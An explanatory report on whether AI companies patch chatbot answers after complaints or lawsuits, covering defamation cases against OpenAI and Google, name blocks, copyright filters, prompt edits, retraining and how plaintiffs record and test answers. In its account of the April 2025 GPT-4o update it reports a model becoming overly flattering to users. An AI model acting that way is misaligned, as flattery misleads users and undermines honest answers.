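# Whether AI companies fix chatbot answers after being sued, and what that does to the evidence

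## What a chatbot's answer has to prove in a dispute

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI run on computers that their makers control, and the makers change the chatbots often. When somebody complains, in public or in court, that a chatbot gave a false or harmful answer, the company can alter the system so that the answer stops appearing. A change aimed at a reported answer, or at a kind of answer, is called a patch or a fix. Answers also change for reasons unrelated to any complaint, such as the side effects of a general update, and this is called drift. After a patch or drift, a judge or researcher who wants to see the old behaviour may have only the records somebody happened to keep. Since 2023, people in the United States have sued over chatbot answers for defamation, copyright infringement and injuries to users.

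One of the first of these suits arose from questions that Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun-rights news site, asked ChatGPT on 3 May 2023. He was asking about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had just filed against Washington State's attorney general. When he pasted in passages from the complaint, ChatGPT summarized them accurately. He then opened a second conversation and gave only the complaint's web address. ChatGPT replied that it could not read web pages, but when he entered the address again, it described a lawsuit that did not exist. It soon said the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host and friend of Riehl's, of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl emailed screenshots to the head of the foundation. The next day Riehl and Walters each re-entered the same words, and neither got the accusation. Walters sued OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, on 5 June. He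 later told OpenAI's lawyers under oath that he knew of nobody who had reproduced the answer.

These details come from the defendant's own filing, OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024). Walters described the same false accusation in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), but disputed how the law should treat it.

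OpenAI almost certainly had not patched the answer when retries within a day failed to reproduce the accusation. Walters never asked for a correction, and according to OpenAI nobody there knew of the answer until he sued. Despite the failed retries, the court could be sure that ChatGPT had made the accusation, because OpenAI had kept the conversation in its output log (the company's stored record of prompts and answers) and filed it as an exhibit.

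### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then picks one. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this as a weighted random choice. A setting called temperature controls the weighting. A high temperature gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. At zero, the software should always pick the most likely token, so the same input should produce the same text.

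In practice, even a temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical answers. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports the results of sending identical prompts repeatedly to two small models. At temperature 0, about 24% of the runs on gpt-4o-mini produced a distinct text, compared with about 9% on llama3.1-8b. At 0.7, almost every run did. The "drift" in the title means variation between runs of an unchanged model. These figures count differences in wording, and two summaries can share few words and both be true, so the figures are little help in estimating how often an accusation would appear in one answer but not the next.

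A chatbot's answers vary partly because the type of chip, and the number of requests it handles together, slightly shift the probabilities of tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these shifts hardly matter for tokens whose probability is near 0 or 1, but matter a good deal between 0.2 and 0.8. The tokens in an invented name plausibly fall in that middle range, since a model that lacks the facts may give several names similar probabilities.

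Failing to reproduce a false answer in a couple of retries establishes little. Suppose the system doesn't change and each attempt is independent. If the false answer appears in one conversation out of five, two attempts will both miss it 64% of the time. If it appears in one out of fifty, fifty attempts will all miss it more than a third of the time.

Sampling, then, picks one answer from a range. Several other things fix the range:

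- The model version is one fixed state of a model, with its own weights (the numbers it learned in training). "ChatGPT" already covered more than one version in May 2023; Riehl's was GPT-3.5 Turbo.
- Ahead of the user's message the company places a system prompt, a set of instructions that it can edit without retraining anything. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chat app built on another firm's model, of producing obscene material. As *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recounts, the court looked to their changes to the system prompt and safety settings, although they had not modified the model.
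- Retrieval means fetching web pages or documents at the moment of the question and giving them to the model. Riehl's version had none. Where a chatbot does have it, the answer also depends on what the web held that day, and nobody may be able to restore that: *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) records that in the New York Times's copyright suit the Bing search index was no longer available, because of constant updating.
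- An output filter, which is software outside the model, can block or cut an answer before the user sees it.
- The conversation so far counts as input. Riehl's first conversation contained the text of the lawsuit and his second did not, which probably explains most of the difference between them.
- Account settings matter too. A paid plan may open up other models (Riehl bought one that same day), and some products draw on a user's earlier chats or private data, which, as the legal scholars behind *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) point out, changes the results.

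The user controls the question and some of the settings, but the company can change nearly everything else without announcing it. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) warns that a researcher who requests the same model by name may get different outputs if the provider has altered the hosted system. OpenAI gives developers a version name and a "system fingerprint" that describes the configuration behind an answer. However, according to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), the fingerprint changes frequently, and fixing the random seed does not make the answers fully repeatable. An outside investigator usually cannot verify that the model being tested is the one that caused the harm. To fill this gap, *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) proposes "model version attestation",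 meaning proof of which version gave the answer.

### Four things a plaintiff may need to show

The law varies by state and by type of claim. In Delaware, a defamation plaintiff must prove that the defendant published a defamatory statement about the plaintiff to a third party, that the third party understood it as defamatory, and that it injured the plaintiff. A public figure must also prove "actual malice," meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. For a chatbot, most of this depends on whether it gave the answer, how often, to whom, and what the company knew.

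A log or a well-made screenshot is direct evidence of whether the chatbot gave the disputed answer. Getting the same answer from the live product months later makes the screenshot more believable, since it shows that the system can produce that answer. Someone who fails to get it learns only about today's product, and not much, because the chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

Measuring how often a chatbot gave a false answer takes two numbers, the share of relevant questions that draw that answer and the number of people who asked. Repeated tests can estimate the share for the version tested. The number of people who asked would be recorded only in the company's logs, if at all. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over statements by its AI products that he had committed sexual assault and other crimes. He alleges that Google's AI "admitted" giving false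 statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not reasonably call the AI a habitual liar and then rely on its word. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge, Adams (2026), let the number stand, but only because a Delaware court at that early stage considers whether a claim is possible, not whether it is probable. Chatbots readily invent figures, and this one would probably not survive without logs to support it.

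Proving who saw the answer takes witnesses, because later tests cannot show it. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, alleges in a suit against Google that former customers said they had cancelled after reading in Google search results about a state lawsuit against the firm. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that there was no such lawsuit. Starbuck describes but does not name two people who approached him about what they had read, and his lawyer conceded that identifying them could become a problem. The only known reader in Walters's case did not believe the answer, and the Georgia court counted that against Walters. Adams noted that Delaware does not require proof that the reader believed the statement.

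Evidence of what the company knew comes mostly from letters, emails and internal records, but dated tests can add to it. Starbuck says he wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 statements he is suing over date from 14 August or later. Proving that the right people at Google read the letters, could have acted and did not would be evidence of malice. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, makes a similar argument. He says he complained to Google in May 2025, and Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) lists false answers that he alleges continued until late September 2026. Google had not responded to the amended complaint by mid-October, but it had earlier argued that its AI summaries carried a disclaimer and were starting points for research, not statements of fact. The alleged answers range from a life sentence for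 murdering three women to a past as a drug "kingpin". This variation could mean that Google did nothing, or that it fixed one answer and the system produced another.

### Where a lawsuit leaves room for change

A dispute often starts with a notice letter, in which a lawyer describes the answer and demands a correction. In 2023 lawyers for Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, gave OpenAI 28 days to correct ChatGPT's claim that he had gone to prison over a bribery scandal, when he had actually been the whistleblower. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of five such disputes, reports that Hood never sued. A company normally can't aim a patch at the answer until it receives such a letter or an earlier complaint from the user, so any change before then is drift rather than a targeted fix.

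The complaint is the document that opens the suit. The defendant commonly responds with a motion to dismiss, and the judge then assumes that the allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. This stage can take months. Walters sued in June 2023 and cleared it in January 2024, after the case spent time in federal court. Starbuck sued in October 2025 and cleared it in July 2026. Google's product had changed well before then. Starbuck first complained in December 2023 about a chatbot called Bard, which Google combined with Gemini two months later.

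In discovery, each side must hand over relevant evidence and answer questions under oath. The federal rule covers electronic data stored in any medium, and litigants increasingly use it to request prompts, outputs and conversation logs, according to Subject to Inquiry's *New Frontiers in Spoliation* (2026). Most plaintiffs first see the company's own records at this stage. Expert reports are prepared during or after discovery, so an expert who tests the live product may be testing a version several updates later than the one that gave the answer.

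The next stage is summary judgment, when the judge can decide the case without a trial if the parties have no real dispute about the facts that matter. Walters lost at this stage on 19 May 2025, a little over two years after Riehl's conversation. The judge found that a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact, that Walters had not shown fault, and that he had no damages to recover. Cases that get past this stage go to trial unless the parties settle.

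None of these stages by itself prevents the company from shipping general updates or, from the first notice onward, patching the chatbot. But a party must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit. Faegre Drinker's *Your Next Litigation Hold Should Cover AI Chat Logs* (2026) stresses that this duty can begin before anyone files a complaint, and a credible notice letter may be enough to trigger it. Losing or destroying such evidence is called spoliation, and federal Rule 37(e) deals with the consequences for electronic records, as Kilpatrick Townsend's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs* explains. In principle, a company can correct the live chatbot and still meet its duty by keeping the logs, the old system prompt, the filter rules and the weights.

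### Reasons to patch and reasons not to

The most obvious reason to patch an answer is that it is false or dangerous and the next user may believe it. Patching also limits damages, since fewer people see the answer, and weakens the argument that the company did not care. T. Markus Funk and Hope Anderson, lawyers at White & Case, predicted in Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) that courts will likely treat inaction after notice as evidence of reckless disregard. General efforts to reduce errors also help a company's defense. Goldman read the Walters ruling, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, as implying that such efforts rule out actual malice.

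A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. In 2026 two Munich publishers complained that Google's AI summaries tied them to fraudulent schemes. Google did not correct the summaries after a cease-and-desist letter, according to press accounts that ASIS International cites. Google argued that it was not responsible for the content, but a German court disagreed. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* reports that the court ordered Google to remove the statements immediately or pay a fine. When a company has already removed an answer, the court has less to order and the press has less to show. Starbuck's earlier dispute with Meta began, by his own account as Fortune quoted it, when a motorcycle dealership posted a screenshot of Meta AI's claims about him.

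However, somebody has to find the cause of the error, write the change and test it, for what may be one of a great many complaints. OpenAI's expert in the Walters case, Jules White, testified that nobody can foresee and prevent every way a model might err, and that checking answers for accuracy in real time would make the product less useful. White was a paid witness and was talking about errors in general. Stopping one known falsehood about one named person is a much smaller job, though a crude block on a name would also suppress true answers about everyone who shares it.

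A company may also worry that a correction will look like an admission of fault. Keene alleges that Google privately apologised to him and called the statements an unknown error by its AI platform, and his amended complaint uses that apology to argue that Google knew. A cautious lawyer could expect a correction to be used the same way, because both an apology and a correction suggest that the company received the complaint and thought it had merit.

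## How a company changes what its chatbot says

A company can patch a chatbot's answer by using software to block it before it reaches the screen, changing what the model reads before answering, or changing the model itself. The first two methods are generally quick and easy to reverse, while changing the model takes longer and can alter answers that nobody complained about.

### Blocking a name or phrase

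The simplest patch is a list of forbidden names or phrases. An employee adds an entry, and software outside the model ends the conversation whenever that entry appears. Adding an entry should take minutes, since nobody has to retrain the model.

ChatGPT users came across blocks of this kind in late 2024. On 26 November, a Reddit user asked why ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Cuthbertson (2024), in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*, reported that the chat ended with the message "I'm unable to produce a response", and users had to open a new one. A reporter's tests for 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* produced the same error for two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* added to the list David Faber and Brian Hood, the Australian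 mayor whose lawyers had written to OpenAI in 2023.

On 3 December OpenAI told the Guardian that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name", ZME Science reported. TechCrunch, as quoted by Mind Matters, identified it as an internal privacy tool and reported a statement from OpenAI that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. "David Mayer" soon worked again, but the other names still triggered the error, so the glitch explains only that one name. The other blocks look deliberate, though OpenAI did not publicly explain each one.

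Whether a chatbot blocks a name doesn't prove whether that person complained. Reddit users suspected that David Mayer de Rothschild was behind one block, but he told the Guardian that he had never asked for his name to be removed. Mark Walters was suing OpenAI at the time, but his name wasn't blocked when reporters tried it.

404 Media reported that the name "David Mayer" ended the chat wherever it appeared in a user's prompt, so pasting in an article that mentioned him would presumably have ended it too. A block like this is about the easiest patch for outsiders to spot, because it produces the same abrupt error every time, unlike ordinary variation between answers. It leaves the model's weights unchanged. ZME Science described ChatGPT crashing as it started to type the name, which is consistent with separate software checking the output of an unchanged model.

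### Filtering answers that match protected text

A list of names can't prevent regurgitation, where a model repeats text from its training data. The company would have to compare each answer with everything it wants to protect, which may be millions of articles. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, has an optional filter that compares each suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code with public code on GitHub, and hides any match or near match. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) says that ChatGPT appeared to have a similar filter for some kinds of content.

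A basic matching filter works like this:

1. The company cuts the protected text into short overlapping sequences, for example of eight words each: words 1 to 8, then 2 to 9, and so on. A 1,000-word article yields 993 sequences.
2. It stores the sequences in a compact form that software can search very quickly.
3. When the model writes an answer, the software cuts the answer up in the same way and looks up each sequence.
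4. If enough of them match, the software withholds the answer, cuts it short or has it rewritten.

Engineers often use a Bloom filter for the compact form. It consists of a row of m bits, all starting at 0, and k hash functions. Each hash function turns text into a number that picks out a position in the row, and the same text always gives the same number. To store a sequence, the software sets its k positions to 1. To check a sequence from an answer, it looks at that sequence's k positions. If any of them is 0, the sequence was never stored, and if all are 1, it probably was.

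A Bloom filter never misses a stored sequence, because nothing ever turns a 1 back into a 0. It can raise false alarms, though, when other sequences happen to have filled all k positions. How often this happens depends on how full the row is. Storing n sequences means setting a bit kn times, and each time a given bit has a 1 − 1/m chance of escaping. It is therefore still 0 at the end with probability (1 − 1/m)^(kn), which is close to e^(−kn/m). *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching* (2019) uses ρ for the share of bits set to 1, which comes to about 1 − e^(−kn/m). A sequence that nobody stored causes a false alarm with probability ρ^k. Substituting for ρ gives the usual formula, which also appears in *Bloofi* (2015):

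false-alarm rate ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

Suppose the filter holds n = 1 million sequences in m = 10 million bits and uses k = 7 hash functions. (These numbers are illustrative, not any company's real settings.) Then kn/m is 0.7, e^(−0.7) is about 0.497, and the false-positive rate is (1 − 0.497)^7, or about 0.8%. The filter takes up 1.25 megabytes, while the sequences would take up roughly 50 as plain text. Seven hash functions is nearly the best choice, since the rate is lowest when k = (m/n) ln 2, or about 6.9.

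The 0.8% false-alarm rate applies to each sequence checked. A 300-word answer contains 293 eight-word sequences, so a filter that acted on a single hit would wrongly stop about nine such answers in ten. Doubling both m and k lowers the rate to about 0.007% per sequence, which would still wrongly stop 2% of the answers. Requiring several hits in a row helps much more. If false alarms are independent, five in a row would occur in roughly one 300-word answer in a hundred million. A filter that required five would still catch any copied passage of twelve words or more.

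*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a full system built on this principle. A filter stores every 25-character sequence of the protected text, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing. When consecutive sequences appear in an answer, the software joins them into one quotation. If the quotation exceeds a set length, a language model rewrites the answer with instructions to rephrase that passage, and the software checks again. If a quotation over the limit remains after the last round, the user gets a refusal. On one set of news articles, the longest overlap between an answer and the original fell from 542 characters to 54. With the refusal step switched on, the system guarantees that no quotation over the limit gets through, but only for texts in the filter and only for verbatim copying. Long proper names can also trigger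 the filter, although the rewriting model can leave them in place.

A filter like this probably takes weeks to set up, because the company needs the protected texts and has to tune the threshold. Adding another publisher's articles later is quick. The side effects depend on the filter's design. Wei and colleagues tested MemFree, which checks each word as the model generates it and substitutes the model's next choice if the word would complete a stored sequence. When they gave a small Llama 2 model the protected news articles to read, MemFree lowered its score on factual questions about them from 53.9 to 47.3 out of 100.

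A filter that blocks memorized text leaves that text in the model's weights. An outsider may notice a refusal or an answer that stops short, but can't tell from a smooth paraphrase that anything was blocked. Someone who kept a copy of the filter could test whether a particular passage was probably in it, but couldn't recover a list of what the company had chosen to block, because the filter holds no text.

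### Editing the system prompt

A company can tell the model in advance not to give an answer by adding a sentence or two to the system prompt. Bing Chat's prompt included an instruction not to reply with content that violates copyright. An edit can take effect within hours. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, far too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the harm quickly, and began withdrawing the update the next day.

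An instruction makes some answers less likely without ruling them out. Wei and colleagues scored each method by how often its answers were less similar to the protected text than those of another method picked at random. With news articles supplied to the model, the best of six system prompts raised the score of the small Llama 2 model from 25.4% to 59.1%, ahead of MemFree at 45.7%. On a model ten times the size, the prompt scored only 28.4% and MemFree 62.8%. Both models date from 2023, and newer ones probably follow instructions better. But the rare failures matter most in a dispute, and the instruction did badly at preventing them. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the longest overlap on the first set of articles was 542 characters with or without it.

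An instruction added to a chatbot's prompt goes into every conversation, including those unrelated to the complaint. In a test where a small model had memorized articles, a prompt meant to protect some of them lowered its score on factual questions from 40.5 to 33.4, and the score fell about as much for articles that nobody had asked to protect. Outsiders usually aren't told about an edit. The answer may become a polite refusal or a vaguer statement, which is hard to tell from chance variation in a few tries. The weights don't change, so restoring the old prompt should bring back the old range of answers.

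### Changing retrieval or switching a feature off

When a system answers from web pages, the error may come from the pages. The company can keep certain pages away from the model, or it can stop the AI from answering certain queries. Google did both in May 2024, shortly after it began showing AI Overviews (AI-written summaries above the search results) to everyone in the United States. Users shared summaries that advised them to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. Some of the strange answers then started to disappear, and Business Insider reported speculation that Google was removing them by hand. A Google spokesperson told The Verge, in an email quoted by beSpacific, that the company was "taking swift action" to remove AI Overviews on certain queries where its content policies called for it.

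Google explained the errors more fully in a blog post, *AI Overviews*. Google said that hardly anyone had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, and that few websites took the question seriously. The summary relied on one of the only pages on the subject, a piece of satire that a geological software company had republished. Google blamed other bad answers on sarcastic forum posts. It announced more than a dozen technical improvements about two weeks after the launch, on 31 May according to Newsday (2024). It showed fewer summaries for nonsensical queries, drew less on satire, and limited its use of forum posts and other user-written material where it might mislead. It also tightened the rules on which health queries get a summary.

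Google wrote that it does not simply "fix" queries one by one, but the same post mentions removing individual responses that broke its policies. Google also complained of a very large number of faked screenshots and encouraged people who saw them to run the search themselves. This is a fair test while the system stays the same, but once Google has removed a genuine answer, people who run the search can't tell it from a fake.

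A similar episode in January 2026 shows how narrow a removal can be. After The Guardian found that AI Overviews gave misleading normal ranges for liver tests, without allowing for factors such as age and sex, Google removed the summaries for two queries, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that neither search still produced one. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) noted that Google had removed summaries only for specific phrases, not for health searches as a whole. According to International Business Times UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*, similar questions could still bring up a summary. A Google spokesperson declined to comment on individual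 removals but said the company acts when summaries lack context or fall short of its policies.

Switching off a summary also removes any correct information it contained, and using fewer forum posts loses some good first-hand advice along with the jokes. Neither change alters the model's weights. But if the rocks answer came from one satirical page, keeping that page from the model removes the source of the error, while switching off the summary leaves a system that might make the same mistake on a related query.

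### Further training

To change what the model itself tends to say, a company has to train it further. OpenAI's post on GPT-4o describes two stages of this training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from a broad set of ideal responses written by people or by other models. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's responses to prompts on whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. To stop a model from repeating a false accusation, a company might add training examples that pair questions about the accused person with accurate answers or an admission that the model does not know.

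Updating the model takes much longer than editing a prompt. OpenAI combines many separate adjustments into one update, then runs automated tests, has experts try the model, and gives it to a small group of users. It released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every two to three months. A correction held for the next update could easily come out after a plaintiff has sued.

The April 2025 update shows how training can go wrong. OpenAI had made changes that each looked beneficial, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Automated tests looked good and trial users liked the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

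Unlearning is a more targeted kind of training. The company chooses some texts for the model to forget and others for it to retain, then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen the first set. Wei and colleagues tried four versions on the small Llama 2 model after training it on news articles. The most effective raised the score for avoiding the protected text from 19.6% to 66.2%. It also lowered the score on factual questions about those articles from 40.5 to 28.3, and about other news articles that were not targeted for removal from 40.6 to 24.7. They cautioned that the text could still reappear after unlearning.

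Outsiders see little of how a company changes its chatbot's answers. OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the April update and that its release notes contained too little information about the changes. A company could correct one answer within a general update, and even an accurate release note might not mention the correction.

### Replacing or withdrawing the model

A company can also replace the whole model. Building a new one may take many months, but returning to an old one is quick if the company has kept it. OpenAI started releasing a flattering version of GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. After monitoring usage and user feedback over the weekend, it began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April. This took around 24 hours, partly because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company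 called the update "overly flattering or agreeable" and said it was testing further fixes.

The Decoder (2025) reported on 29 April that OpenAI had finished restoring the old version for free users overnight and would finish doing so for paying users later that day. For some hours, two people could ask "GPT-4o" the same question and get answers from different versions. The name had covered at least six versions in a year, counting the original release and five major updates.

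Replacing a model changes all of a chatbot's behavior at once, including whatever users liked about the old model. The change is easy to notice when the company announces it or renames the product, but an unannounced swap under the same name can pass for ordinary variation. After a company withdraws a model from the public, the model's weights still exist until someone deletes them. This is true of a short-lived update and of a model that the company retires altogether, as OpenAI later did with GPT-4o.

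Faults in the systems that run a model can also change its answers. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) cite three bugs that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. One misrouted up to 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4, with no version change to alert developers. In their own small test, Sonnet 4 wrote code that passed every check one day and code that failed one check the next. They took this as a sign of an unannounced change, but with only three to five runs per prompt, it could easily have been chance. They acknowledge that outsiders can't readily tell whether a change came from new weights, a new safety policy, the serving system or randomness.

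### Suppressing an answer and removing its cause

A company can suppress an answer without changing the model's weights by adding a block, a filter or a line in the system prompt. The model can still produce the old answer, and an expert with the saved weights and the earlier settings could probably reproduce it. Further training changes the weights, so the expert would then need a copy from before that training.

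Removing text from a model is also difficult. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) tests a drastic remedy, taking the text out of the training data before training the model. The experimenters discarded every training passage that shared a run of n tokens with the target text, so a smaller n removed more. Even this did not always stop the model from completing the text word for word. A false accusation may have no source text to delete. Nobody has pointed to a document that accused Mark Walters of embezzlement, and ChatGPT seems to have put the story together from general patterns in its training. A company can train a model to stop telling such a story, but its engineers may be unable to say whether the model has lost the tendency or only expresses it less often.

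## Recording an answer and testing whether it was fixed

Outsiders usually have to infer a patch by comparing the chatbot's answers from before and after it, and the comparison is limited by what somebody saved at the time.

### What to save

Most people who come across a false answer take a screenshot. It often leaves out the earlier messages, in which the user may have asked for fiction or supplied the false claim. It is also easy to fake, since anyone can use a browser's built-in tools to edit the text of a web page before taking the screenshot. Even a genuine screenshot records only one of the answers the chatbot might have given.

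A stranger should be able to repeat the test from the saved record, which takes more than the answer itself:

| What to save | Why |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation from the first message, as text or an account export | Earlier messages affect the answer |
| Date, time and time zone | The company can find the conversation in its log, and others can compare the date with known updates |
| Account, plan, country, custom instructions and saved memories | Two users may get different answers to the same words |
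| Product and route (website, phone app or developer access) | The company may run different prompts and filters on each |
| Model name, plus any version string or system fingerprint | One product name can cover many versions |
| Settings for web search, reasoning and temperature | Each can change the range of answers |
| Copies of the web pages the chatbot cited | A link may lead to a different page next month |
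| Every repeated run, including those without the false answer | Nobody can work out a rate from the hits alone |

A model's answers can differ between the chatbot's website and its API, a channel that lets software send prompts directly. Researchers usually use the API because they can automate it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the API with the ChatGPT website in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional beliefs. GPT-4o referred this user to outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. An expert who automates the tests may therefore be measuring a different system from the one that answered the plaintiff, even though OpenAI's documentation presents the API models as a way to evaluate the website's behavior.

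The user can protect the saved files by recording a hash of each one, which is a short string that software computes from the file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so computing it again later shows whether anyone has altered the file since, though not whether the file was genuine to begin with. If the user emails the hash to somebody else on the same day, that shows the file wasn't made up later. The company's own log is better evidence than any of this, and a prompt letter to the company giving the account and the exact time makes the log much easier to find.

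### Getting the record into court

In a US federal court, a party that offers a record must authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party says it is. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard, requiring only enough evidence to support a finding that the record is genuine. State courts, which issued the Walters and Starbuck rulings, have their own rules, many of which resemble the federal ones.

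Under Rule 901(b)(1), a witness with knowledge can authenticate a recorded answer. Riehl, for example, could testify that he typed the questions and that his screenshots show what he saw. Rule 901(b)(9) suits automated tests because it lets a party describe a system and show that it produces an accurate result. For a chatbot test, "accurate" would have to mean that the test correctly recorded what the chatbot wrote, since the plaintiff's complaint is that the content was false. Critics have faulted the rule for mixing authenticity with reliability, and *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines what might follow from repealing it.

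Rule 902 lets a party replace the authenticating witness with a written certificate. Under 902(13), a qualified person certifies a record that an electronic system generated, so an OpenAI engineer could certify a conversation log. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, and the person certifying the copy usually relies on matching hashes. Neither certificate establishes that the content is reliable. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) repeats earlier guidance that an opponent can still object to the reliability of a record certified under 902(13). Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, which drafts changes to these rules.

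An opponent usually can't keep out a screenshot just by pointing out that people fake them. Furman cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which the defense wanted to demonstrate how easily someone can fake a text message. An appeals court upheld the exclusion of the demonstration because the defense had not connected it to Peterson's case.

The committee has drafted a similar rule for deepfakes, Rule 901(c). A party claiming that AI fabricated an item would first have to offer evidence of it, and the other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The draft covers text and images, so it would apply to an AI-generated picture of a conversation, but apparently not to one faked by hand in a browser. The committee is keeping the draft in reserve for now because courts have seen few such disputes. Only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had faced a deepfake challenge,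 according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

Under proposed Rule 707, a party offering AI output in place of an expert's opinion would have to show that the output rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, as a human expert's opinion must. The proposal has stalled. Public comment closed in February 2026, and in May the committee revised the text but did not send it forward. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee above it took no action in June either, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association had called the rule redundant, and the drafters planned to hear from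 more experts in the autumn. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

Rule 707 probably wouldn't apply to a disputed chatbot answer. Walters offered ChatGPT's accusation as the statement that injured him, as a libel plaintiff would offer a newspaper article, not as an expert's view on whether he had embezzled money. The rule could matter for Starbuck's figure of 2,843,917 users, which he says came from Google's AI. Under the revised committee note, judges should consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. Reproducing the output may be impossible if the chatbot has since changed.

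### Disputes over a plaintiff's own tests

Lawyers often test a chatbot before suing and put the most damaging results in the complaint. The defendant then wants to see the rest. US law protects "work product", meaning material that a party or its lawyers prepare for litigation, from disclosure. A court can order a party to hand over factual work product if the other side has a substantial need for it, but courts rarely order the disclosure of material that reveals a lawyer's thinking.

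In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright suit in California, authors attached ChatGPT's summaries of their books to the complaint. OpenAI asked for all the prompts and outputs from their testing, including failed attempts. A magistrate judge sided with OpenAI in June 2024, but in August the district judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, narrowed the order. She reasoned that the prompts reflected the lawyers' ideas about how to question ChatGPT, and that the authors had not given up protection for the other results by using some in the complaint. The authors had to produce the prompts and account settings behind the examples in the complaint, but not the failed attempts.

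In the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, Exhibit J to the complaint shows ChatGPT copying the newspaper's articles. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reported that on 3 March 2026, OpenAI asked Judge Ona Wang to order the plaintiffs to produce the prompts and outputs used to create the exhibit. OpenAI also wanted to question under oath the consultant who worked on it. Under federal rules, a party usually cannot question an expert whom the other side hired to help prepare its case but does not plan to call as a witness.

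Defendants are right that failed attempts matter, because fifty copied articles are much stronger evidence of a common problem if the tester tried 60 prompts than if the tester tried 60,000. But disclosing all of a lawyer's prompts shows the defendant what the other side thought worth trying and, if the chatbot is still running, what to patch.

A plaintiff can avoid much of this dispute by keeping the lawyers' exploratory prompts separate from the test that will go to the jury. An expert witness can choose the prompts and the number of runs in advance, then disclose every result. Anyone who wants a court to accept a figure for how often the chatbot gives an answer already has to disclose the runs in which it didn't.

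### Counting answers before and after

If a false answer was rare to begin with, its absence from a few retries is almost no evidence of a fix. When a chatbot gives the answer once in 500 tries on average, the chance that it won't appear in 20 retries is (499/500)^20, or 96%. A tester would need about 1,500 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A more frequent answer is easier to study. Suppose a tester asks one question 200 times before a suit, each time in a new conversation, and gets a false accusation in 12 of them. After the suit the tester does another 200 runs and never gets it. Fisher's exact test takes the total of 12 accusations as given and calculates how likely they all were to land in the first 200 runs if the system had stayed the same. The first accusation has a 200/400 chance of landing there, the next 199/399, and so on:

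p = (200/400) × (199/399) × … × (189/389) ≈ 0.0002

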